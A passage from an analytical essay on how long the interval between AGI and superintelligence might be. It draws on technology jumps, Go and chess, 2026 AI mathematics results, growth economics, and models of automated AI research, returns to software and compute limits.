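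Whether a technology appears to jump also depends on what is measured. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy per unit of weight, but they may not have been any cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. The researchers found 32 large jumps across 16 single features of products, such as the size of a ship, but none across six measures of how well a product did its job. Being good at nearly all cognitive tasks seems closer to overall performance than to a single feature. This is some reason to expect fairly smooth progress towards AGI and superintelligence, though six trends is not many.

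A jump shows that something arrived early, but not how soon a much better version followed. The same histories contain some information about that too.

| First success | Next big improvement | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 62.5 metres | Tallest Egyptian pyramid, 146.5 metres | About a century, then nearly 4,000 years with nothing taller |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858, which worked for about a month | Second working cable, 1866 | 8 years |
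| *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it | A larger ship | About 40 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919, at 106 knots | Crossing at 174 knots, 1938 | 19 years |
| First ceramic superconductor, 1986, at about 30 kelvin | Over 90 kelvin in 1987, about 125 kelvin by 1988 | 1 to 2 years |

The long gaps often had little to do with technical difficulty. Most of the delay between the two cables came from a lack of support, and the *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds, so nobody had much reason to build a bigger ship. With superconductors, researchers learned from the discovery which family of materials to try next, and many were eager to try. Companies already spending heavily on AI are more like the superconductor researchers than the owners of the *Great Eastern*.

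Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in the pace of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the rise in the superconductor temperature record sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. She infers that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, which would support the idea that a second step tends to follow soon after a surprising first one. But she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

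People could have seen some of the jumps coming. Aeroplanes improved for sixteen years before one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic, and until then they had no effect on the record for the fastest crossing. When they had the range, all their earlier gains in speed counted at once. Something similar could happen with AI that improves steadily at every part of a job but can't yet finish the job alone.

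### Games

Board games provide the clearest cases of machines passing through the whole range of human ability. Draughts programs took between 33 and 38 years to get from beginner level to beyond the best human, whom they passed in 1994 (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*). Chess programs took around 50 years, AI Impacts estimates, and Go programs took over 30, ending in 2017 (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). Even getting from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft took about 21 years (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020).

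Progress in chess was also very steady. AI Impacts found no jump in the best program's rating equal to more than ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018.

The recent history of Go looks very different. In October 2015, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional in an even game. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history, 4–1, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0. In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which had learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

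Elo ratings show how large these steps were. The gap between two players' ratings gives the share of games that the stronger one should win:

expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero gives ratings of 3,144 for the version that beat Fan, 3,739 for the version that beat Lee and 5,185 for the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero. The program gained 595 points between the matches against Fan and Lee, enough to win about 97% of games against its earlier self. Over the next nineteen months it gained 1,446 more, so AlphaGo Zero should lose to the version that beat Lee about once in 4,000 games. These ratings come partly from programs playing each other, so the exact numbers may not carry over to games against people. But Go is still a clear case in which the step beyond the best humans was fast and bigger than the step before it.

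Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) contrasts AlphaGo's leap in under half a year with Grace's finding that chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. Go programs had also improved fairly gradually before AlphaGo. The two accounts are compatible because they start from different levels of skill. If the first AGI resembles a beginner, the game histories suggest an interval of decades, and if it resembles a professional, Go suggests a year or two. The professional level seems the closer match, because AGI must match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, including the jobs of skilled professionals.

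Still, Go is unusually easy for a machine to improve at quickly. The rules determine exactly who has won, so a program can score its own games without human help. It can also play them quickly, and AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in its first three days. It always played against a copy of itself, so its opponent improved at the same rate. A program learning to run a hospital has none of these advantages, because a practice run takes years and people will disagree about whether it went well. AlphaGo Zero was also superhuman only at Go, and it changed very little outside the game.

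### Mathematics

Mathematics is much broader than Go, but computers can check whether a proof is correct, just as they can check who won a game of Go. AI has recently progressed quickly on FrontierMath, a set of difficult, mostly unpublished problems from the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

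The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. The corrections dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But even if errors had made 40% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a perfect system would still have scored about 60%, so bad questions explain only a small part of the rise.

Benchmark questions have known answers, so it is more impressive that AI has produced proofs for open problems in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented an AI-written solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds rising to infinity in a finite time, and OpenAI's system produced a proof that they can. Hindustan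 Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI released more than 700 further papers in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are spread out.

Other people have checked these results to very different degrees. The table shows their status in late November 2026, based on two Hindustan Times articles, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* and *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

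| Claimed result | What is public | State of the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breakdown, with an outside force pushing the fluid (OpenAI) | Paper and Lean proof | The Clay institute says the problem has "apparently been settled", but the paper and the Lean proof don't match |
| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI) | The AI's output | Experts can examine it |
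| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI) | An announcement; the 1,147-page proof is private | Only a committee of five physicists has the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | 17 million lines of Lean | Lean specialists have certified it |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown with no outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI help) | 79-page paper without a necessary data file | Outsiders can't yet check it fully |

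The Riemann proof has the strongest support. A Lean check only shows that the code proves the statement it was given, so specialists had to confirm that this statement correctly expressed the hypothesis. They used a version that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement, and several separate programs checked the proof itself. One of these programs accepted the whole proof in less than half an hour, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The newsletter thezvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. No one yet fully understands the proof. International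 Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude often "outpaced" him, though he chose the promising approach.

A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the company's paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Separately, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on his unpublished work, which the company denies.

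AI went from failing at nearly all of the hardest benchmark problems to helping settle the Riemann hypothesis in about sixteen months, whereas games took decades. The length of the interval again depends on the starting point, since a program called Logic Theorist was already proving simple theorems in 1956. But at least in proving things, AI seems to have covered most of the distance between a good student and the limits of human knowledge in a couple of years.

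### Whether AI research will go the same way

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI may be only months, and at most a couple of years, from matching the best human AI researchers. He had previously been much more sceptical, and now expects superintelligence to follow soon after.

Patel's argument begins with AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 it reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. His general picture is right, though he exaggerates a little when he says that AI could barely solve any school competition problems in 2024, because DeepMind's specialised systems reached silver-medal standard at the Olympiad that July.

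He then considers an objection from Toby Ord, who finds "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or discover profound new fields of mathematics. Patel agrees that progress has favoured well-defined problems, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. A new concept often matters more to mathematicians than the answer to a particular question, because they mostly want to understand things. AI companies mostly want to know which methods train a better model, even if nobody understands why they work. Trying thousands of ideas and combining findings from neighbouring fields would therefore be extremely useful in AI research.

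Patel's main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Many researchers had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, was promising. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a tireless system that knew the whole literature might have found it first. But this is much easier to say in hindsight. Researchers in 2015 had many promising ideas and still had to work out which ones to combine.

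Christiano (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research the way it has automated mathematics. The forecast is notable because he made the best-known argument for a slow takeoff, although the takeoff he calls "slow" is still very fast.

The main reply to Patel is that research is harder to check than a proof. Lean gives the same answer every time, so luck can't make a wrong proof pass, but it can make a useless method look good in an AI experiment. Suppose a new training method really does reduce a model's errors by 1%, but luck typically moves the error rate by about 1% from one training run to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 16 runs with the new method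 and 16 without it. They would then have to find out whether the method still helped in a much larger model, and whether it had made the model better or just taught it to score well on the test.

Some judgements take far longer to check. In the interview *Grant Sanderson*, Patel and Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, discussed how it can take a century to verify the value of a conceptual breakthrough. They also discussed why many real-world tasks don't fit the practice environments that companies use to train AI. AI research also involves judgements that are slow to check, such as which abilities to work on, or whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere.

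Patel raised a version of this worry with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in February 2026. In the newsletter post *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, thezvi reports Amodei's answer that models trained on checkable tasks also improve at other tasks. He mostly agrees with Amodei, though he thinks the models do less well on tasks unlike those in their training. He adds that more work is checkable than people think, because a large task can be split into parts that are checkable.

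Patel seems right about a large part of AI research. Companies can measure whether a change makes training cheaper or code faster, and AI can work through many such changes. The case is weaker for decisions about what to try and what to measure. AI's successes in mathematics don't yet show that it can make those decisions well, because in most of the famous ones people had chosen the problem long before.

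### Apes, humans and economic growth

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky draws an analogy with the evolution of humans from apes. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly six or seven million years ago, which is recent in the history of life. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and built on much the same plan, yet only humans have developed science and reached the Moon. Yudkowsky concludes that a modest change in a mind's design can produce an enormous change in what it can do. He also thinks the difference in intelligence between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with that between a mouse and a person, so AI might pass through the human range very quickly.

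This argument is more about the size of the gap than the time needed to cross it. Modern humans existed for something like 300,000 years before anybody reached the Moon, and they got there by passing knowledge from one generation to the next. Christiano also objected in 2018 that evolution wasn't selecting apes for their skill at science, so it could have missed improvements that would have made them better at it. AI companies are looking for useful abilities at every stage, and they are likely to find them more gradually. The histories of chess, draughts and Go also count against the idea that machines must pass quickly through the human range, though mathematics gives it some support.

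The economist Robin Hanson looks at the growth of the whole economy. In his account, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, about every 900 years after they took up farming, and about every 15 years after the industrial revolution. Each change made growth roughly 60 to 250 times as fast. If another change of the same size happened now, the economy would double every three weeks to three months:

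15 years ÷ 250 ≈ 3 weeks

15 years ÷ 60 = 3 months

In such an economy, output would double at least four times during a one-year interval between AGI and superintelligence, which is as much growth as the present economy produces in about sixty years. But Hanson bases his pattern on only two earlier changes, and his dates and output figures for the distant past are rough guesses. The pattern doesn't show that AI will cause the next change, or that one will happen at all. It also doesn't suggest that one inventor would pull far ahead of everybody else, since farming and industry spread through many societies. Hanson has long disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether a single AI project could quickly outgrow the rest of the world.

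### How the choice of comparison changes the answer

People can use accurate facts to argue for either a short or a long interval, depending on which precedent they choose and when they start the clock. AlphaGo supports a short interval if the clock starts when it beat Lee Sedol, and chess supports a long one if it starts with programs that could barely play. Precedents from other technologies also suggest different intervals, from a year or two for superconductors to forty years for giant ships.

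Comparisons with games and mathematics also make the interval look shorter because results in both can be checked quickly and with certainty. Games and mathematics are probably good guides to the parts of AI research that a computer can score. Ordinary technologies may be better guides to the parts that depend on slow experiments or human judgement, although most of them improved with far less money and effort than companies are now putting into AI.

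In nearly all of these histories, as with the two bombs, people did the work that led to the stronger version, so the slow cases are weak evidence about what would happen if AI took over that work. AlphaGo Zero comes closest to an exception because it produced its own practice games, but human researchers still designed how it learned.

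## How automated AI research could shorten the interval

AI improves partly because companies buy more computer chips and partly because researchers find better ways to use them. Forecasters call the latter "software progress", which covers algorithms, training data and code. Most forecasts of a short interval, including Aschenbrenner's, depend on AI taking over this research.

### How the feedback works

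The automation of AI research begins with coding. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Automating coding alone can't speed research up very much. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI reduces that time to nothing, they work at most twice as fast, because they still have to decide what to try and interpret the results.

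Next, AI takes over choosing experiments. Experiments use scarce computing power, so a researcher who can tell which ones are worth running gets more out of the same chips. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

Finally, AI takes over whole projects. A manager might ask it to find a way to train a model with 10% less computing power, then leave it to work alone for a month. One early system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, though only for a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. Chan and colleagues tentatively project that if recent trends continue, by the middle of 2028 AI will be able to do projects that take people months.

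Once AI can do whole projects as well as an expert, the size of a company's research staff depends on how many chips it has. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is roughly a researcher's working day. This gives:

10 trillion tokens a day ÷ 500,000 tokens per researcher-day = 20 million researchers

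They think the true figure could be ten times lower or higher. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers today, so even the low figure would be a huge increase. But the calculation assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's models, and that no computing power is used to serve paying customers.

The feedback comes from what these researchers discover. If they find a way to run the same AI with half the computing power, the company can run 40 million researchers instead of 20 million on the same chips, and all of them can look for the next improvement. Or they might find a way to train a smarter AI on those chips, which would give the company 20 million better researchers. At the current pace of efficiency improvements, an automated staff would grow a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades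 to grow that much.

### Whether progress speeds up or slows down

A growing staff doesn't guarantee faster progress, because researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first. AI researchers have already learned to remove duplicated text from their training data, for example, and they can't make that discovery again.

The standard way to compare these two forces comes from a 1995 model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones. With S for software efficiency and E for research effort, it is:

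growth rate of S ∝ E^λ × S^(−β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well extra researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, progress is only 1.4 times as fast, because the researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 29% for the same effort.

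When AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, so S can replace E:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β)

Progress therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Forecasters usually express this as a ratio, r = λ ÷ β, called the returns to software research, and progress accelerates when r is above 1. The value of r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

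Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

| λ | r | Length of tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000 times) | Time for twenty doublings (about a million times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 months | 22 months | 34 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 3 months | 30 months | 60 months |
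| 0.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 months | 42 months | 125 months |

Small errors in r matter because their effects compound. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, and with r at 0.8 it takes 7% more. After three doublings, the faster case is only about five weeks ahead, a gap too small to detect reliably with today's measurements, but after twenty it is more than seven years ahead.

Aschenbrenner's 100,000-fold gap is about 17 doublings. Crossing it through software improvements alone would take roughly 31 months at r = 1.2, 50 months at r = 1 and 90 months at r = 0.8. He expects it to take less than a year, which would require the first doubling to take about five weeks, even at r = 1.2.

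Replacing thousands of researchers with millions would speed up research straight away, so a start this fast isn't absurd. If research effort rose a thousandfold and λ were 0.4, progress would become about 16 times as fast (1,000^0.4 ≈ 16). The first doubling would then take about six days instead of three months, and AI would cross Aschenbrenner's gap in about six months, even if r were 0.8. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but a big enough initial jump can make the interval short either way.

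However, that calculation extrapolates the model far beyond the data. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few per cent a year. A thousand times as many researchers might also have to wait for the chips they need for experiments, a problem discussed in the next section.

### Estimates of the returns

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued from past data that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The usual way to estimate r is to compare two growth rates:

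r ≈ growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

If efficiency doubles every eight months while research effort doubles every twelve, r is about 1.5. Both rates are hard to measure. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. Their central estimates of r for three subfields of AI ran from 1.2 to 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues. But the 90% intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one of the three lay entirely above 1.

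Chan and colleagues average these results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They set the first doubling time at 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. With these figures, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months, so a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

A λ of 1.4 is unusually high, though. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas λ in the usual models is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, so their ratio, r, isn't enough to determine it. If both λ and β were half as large, r would still be about 1.4, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months.

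The estimates of r may be too high or too low. They come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some improvements only help at large scale. The transformer, for instance, helps a small model much less than a large one. The growth in computing power would therefore make r look higher than it would be on a fixed number of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training, which would make r look too low.

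The basic equation also implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, how much research AI does per unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

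In his model, efficiency alone can't sustain an explosion because people have to do the remaining tasks, and they hold everything else up. Even with unlimited AI labour, the most research that a company can do is:

maximum research = what people could do alone × (1 − share automated)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Sigma (σ) measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, automating half of the tasks multiplies research by at most about six, and automating 90% multiplies it by at most about 370. Greater capability isn't enough if AI doesn't also get cheaper to run, because the company then spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

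An explosion requires returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli's best estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). When he ran the model many times with values drawn from the plausible ranges, 49% of the runs produced an explosion. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would reduce uncertainty about the outcome more than knowing any other single input, but published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

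Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, asked how much progress an explosion would produce. Their paper for Forethought, a research organisation, starts when AI has fully automated AI research and uses a range of guesses for three quantities:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Initial speed of software progress | 2 to 32 times the recent pace |
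| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Possible improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 factors of ten |

They conclude that there is about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of fitting more than ten. They count a year of progress as a tenfold increase in effective compute, roughly the recent annual gain from better software and more chips combined. Once AI has automated the research, the probability of Aschenbrenner's five tenfold increases in under a year would therefore be somewhere between 20% and 60%.

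The weakest part of the model is its limits on how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become. One author explained in an online comment that he had asked various people for guesses and then had others review them. He agreed that the range should probably be much wider, with more weight on very dramatic explosions. A wider range would also have to allow for software improvements running out sooner.

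These estimates are not very independent. Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, and Tadepalli thanks Davidson and Chan for comments. The estimates also rely on much of the same historical data. It seems that r could easily be above or below 1, and that nobody should be confident about which.

### Whether growth could run away

The term "intelligence explosion" has several meanings. Chan and colleagues use it to mean that AI compresses years of advances into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for AI capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time, which the standard equation implies whenever r is above 1. In the worked example with r at 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 45 months.

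Nobody expects AI to become infinitely capable, so the equation must stop being accurate at some point. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines which equations lead to infinity and which don't. He writes A for AI's capability and considers different rules for how fast A rises. (He also uses the letter r, but for the exponent in this rule, which is 1 + λ − β.)

| A rises at a rate proportional to | Resulting growth |
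|---|---|
| √A | Faster than a straight line but slower than exponential |
| A | Exponential, with a constant doubling time |
| A × log A | Faster than exponential, but finite at every date |
| A^1.001, A² or any higher power | Infinite at a definite date |
| A − A²/K | Exponential at first, then levelling off at K |

The A × log A rule gives growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. It could apply if A were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the number grew. Economists' usual equation only allows for powers of A, so it leaves this case out.

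Ord's main argument is that an improved AI can't help with research until somebody has built it, so the feedback comes in steps. He calls the length of a step the "generation time". If every generation takes at least a day, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so the total at that date is also finite, however large the gains are.

To reach infinity, the generations would have to get shorter very quickly. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI taking over the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would happen within four years. But real generations can't become arbitrarily short, because training models,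 running tests and manufacturing chips all take time.

Ord thinks it plausible that progress would start as exponential growth at the speed of human research, then accelerate as AI shortens the time needed to develop each new generation. Once that time can't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again, at a much higher rate, and eventually level off as AI approaches some limit.

The worked example shows how fast that later exponential growth could be. Suppose r is 1.2, each generation doubles software efficiency and no generation can take less than a month. After about two and a half years, efficiency would be doubling every month. The growth rate would then stop rising, but efficiency would still grow about 4,000-fold every year until it approached its limits. Ord's argument against infinite growth is convincing, but it doesn't rule out a very short interval. He makes a similar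 point himself when he notes that research running steadily at ten times the speed would achieve a decade of progress every year.

His results also imply that an explosion would be hard to recognise. If AI's capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many people would conclude that it was heading for infinity, but the same pattern could continue forever without capability ever becoming infinite. The value of r over a short period is some evidence about the future, but r can change later.

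Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. The same improvement in chess programs is roughly linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Most models define A as efficiency, so the explosion they describe is in the amount of AI labour, and a company could have an enormous number of AI researchers that all shared the same weaknesses.

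### Software, chip design and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI can increase its own numbers: software, where AI improves the software it runs on; chip technology, where it designs better chips; and chip production, where it helps to build more of them. The time needed for one cycle varies enormously between the loops.

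| Feedback | What improves | Time for one turn |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Research done per chip | Seconds to rewrite the tools and instructions around a model, but often three months or more for a large training run |
| Chip design | Computing power per chip | Usually years, and perhaps decades to replace today's most advanced chip-printing technology |
| Chip production | Number of chips | Years to build factories and power supplies |

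The quickest software changes probably can't sustain an intelligence explosion. Ord expects that an AI that repeatedly rewrote its own instructions would soon run out of improvements unless somebody also improved the underlying model. Training a large model takes longer than rewriting instructions, but companies can also keep improving an existing model without starting again.

If the interval is under a year, nearly all the computing will run on chips that exist when AGI arrives, because there won't be time to design and manufacture many better ones. The feedback from better chips to faster research matters more if software progress slows down. If each doubling of cumulative research produced only 0.8 doublings of software efficiency, progress from software alone would slow down. But if the same research also produced 0.3 doublings of the chips' computing power, the AI workforce would grow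 by 1.1 doublings for each doubling of research, and progress would eventually accelerate.

Davidson and colleagues describe their *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) as a rough research note. It covers the three kinds of feedback in turn. A later model by Davidson and others includes both software and hardware. Chan and colleagues report that in this model, automating research in both fast enough could in principle cause explosive growth, even if some tasks were hard to automate. But an explosion that depended on new chips would take years to start, and outsiders could see companies building the factories to make them.

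### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats self-improvement as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. Most of its authors work at Google DeepMind. The paper defines both terms in ways that lengthen the interval. AGI is about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than matching professionals. Superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so perhaps ten times faster.

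The most predictable route is scaling, which means using more computing power, larger models and more data. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending on computing power by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. They multiply these factors to get about 11, which they round down to ten. At that rate, AI would cross Aschenbrenner's gap in five years without any acceleration.

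After ten years, effective compute would have grown ten-billion-fold. A company could then run ten billion copies of an AI for every copy it can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. The authors think that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running much faster than a person, would probably amount to superintelligence even if none was cleverer than a person. They are less sure that the growth can last that long. Extra computing power also helps much less without good methods. Even chess programs needed better ways to search for moves as well as faster computers.

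New paradigms are much harder to forecast. Genewein and colleagues say there is fairly broad agreement that today's methods aren't enough to reach AGI, and that researchers are looking for missing abilities such as learning continuously from experience. They regard most of this work as an evolution of the present approach. A paradigm shift would be something like a completely new design or a way of learning from far less data.

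The timing of such a discovery could greatly shorten or lengthen the interval. If AGI needs a new idea, the search for it delays AGI, but companies may keep buying chips in the meantime. When the idea arrives, they can use it on all of those chips at once. Forecasters call this stock of hardware a "compute overhang", and it could make superintelligence follow AGI very quickly. If only superintelligence needs a new idea, the interval could last until somebody thinks of it. The American hydrogen bomb programme lost a year waiting for such an idea.

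On one account of recursive self-improvement, AI can improve its own code and chips and also produce data that makes later systems better, such as proofs, tools and worked solutions. Programs that learned Go by playing against themselves did a simple version of this. The same account emphasises specialisation, with the example that Einstein couldn't have developed general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. AI systems can specialise too, which frees up computing power for more systems, which can then specialise further.

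This is broader than the equation for r, which mostly describes better code and training methods, so the equation may understate the feedback. But Genewein and colleagues also think that self-improvement could stall, because nobody knows how to build reliable tests of general ability for systems that are better than people at nearly everything. An AI that can't tell whether its successor is better may build a worse one. Genewein and colleagues see no historical precedent for estimating how fast self-improvement would go.

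The remaining route is for many AGIs to form an organisation that is collectively superintelligent, much as a research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of managers than a human one, and copies of the same system could share what they learned almost immediately. But human organisations benefit from employing people who know and notice different things, and it is still unclear whether near-identical copies of one model can work together as productively.

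The answer also affects self-improvement, because it determines λ in the equation. λ will be low if a million copies keep trying the same idea, and higher if they divide up the work much better than people do. In the worked example, raising λ from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the time for twenty doublings from more than ten years to less than three.

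## What could lengthen the interval, and what has been measured so far

The estimates in the last section mostly assume that more and better AI can always speed up research. But research also takes chips, time, data and sometimes laboratories, and the scarcest of these may limit how fast it goes. Some of these limits could make the interval much longer, while others would mainly delay superintelligence's effects outside the AI companies.

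People argued about these limits for years with very little direct evidence until November 2026, when METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, which requires expensive chips. A company that automates its research might gain a thousand automated researchers for every human one it had, without gaining any chips. Each researcher would then have at most a thousandth as much computing power for experiments, because the automated researchers also need chips to run.

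How much this slows research depends on whether careful thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with σ, the same quantity that Tadepalli applied to different kinds of task. If labour and computing power both start at 1 and matter equally, a standard equation gives:

research pace = (½ × labour^((σ − 1) ÷ σ) + ½ × computing power^((σ − 1) ÷ σ))^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

At σ = 1, this becomes the square root of the product of labour and computing power. The table shows what happens when labour grows and computing power doesn't.

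| σ | Research pace with 1,000 times the labour | Research pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |

A thousandfold increase in researchers could make research between two and 32 times as fast, depending on a number that nobody knows. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from a decade of data on four AI companies. Labour replaced computing power easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another, which took into account that experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

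Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that automated researchers would use chips much better than people do, because they would make fewer mistakes and think harder before running experiments. That seems right, but the benefit is limited. If one in ten of today's experiments is useful, even perfect judgement about which to run would yield only ten times as many useful experiments from the same chips.

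A better reply is that experiments need less compute as software improves. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given size. This works as long as small experiments remain informative, and the transformer shows that sometimes they don't. Of all the limits, the compute available for experiments seems the most likely to lengthen the interval itself, because it applies to pure software research.

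### Time for training runs

Companies often spend three months or more training a large model. If every improvement had to wait for a run of that length, a company could build at most four generations a year. To cross Aschenbrenner's 100,000-fold gap in a year, each generation would need about 18 times the effective compute of the last (100,000^(1/4) ≈ 18).

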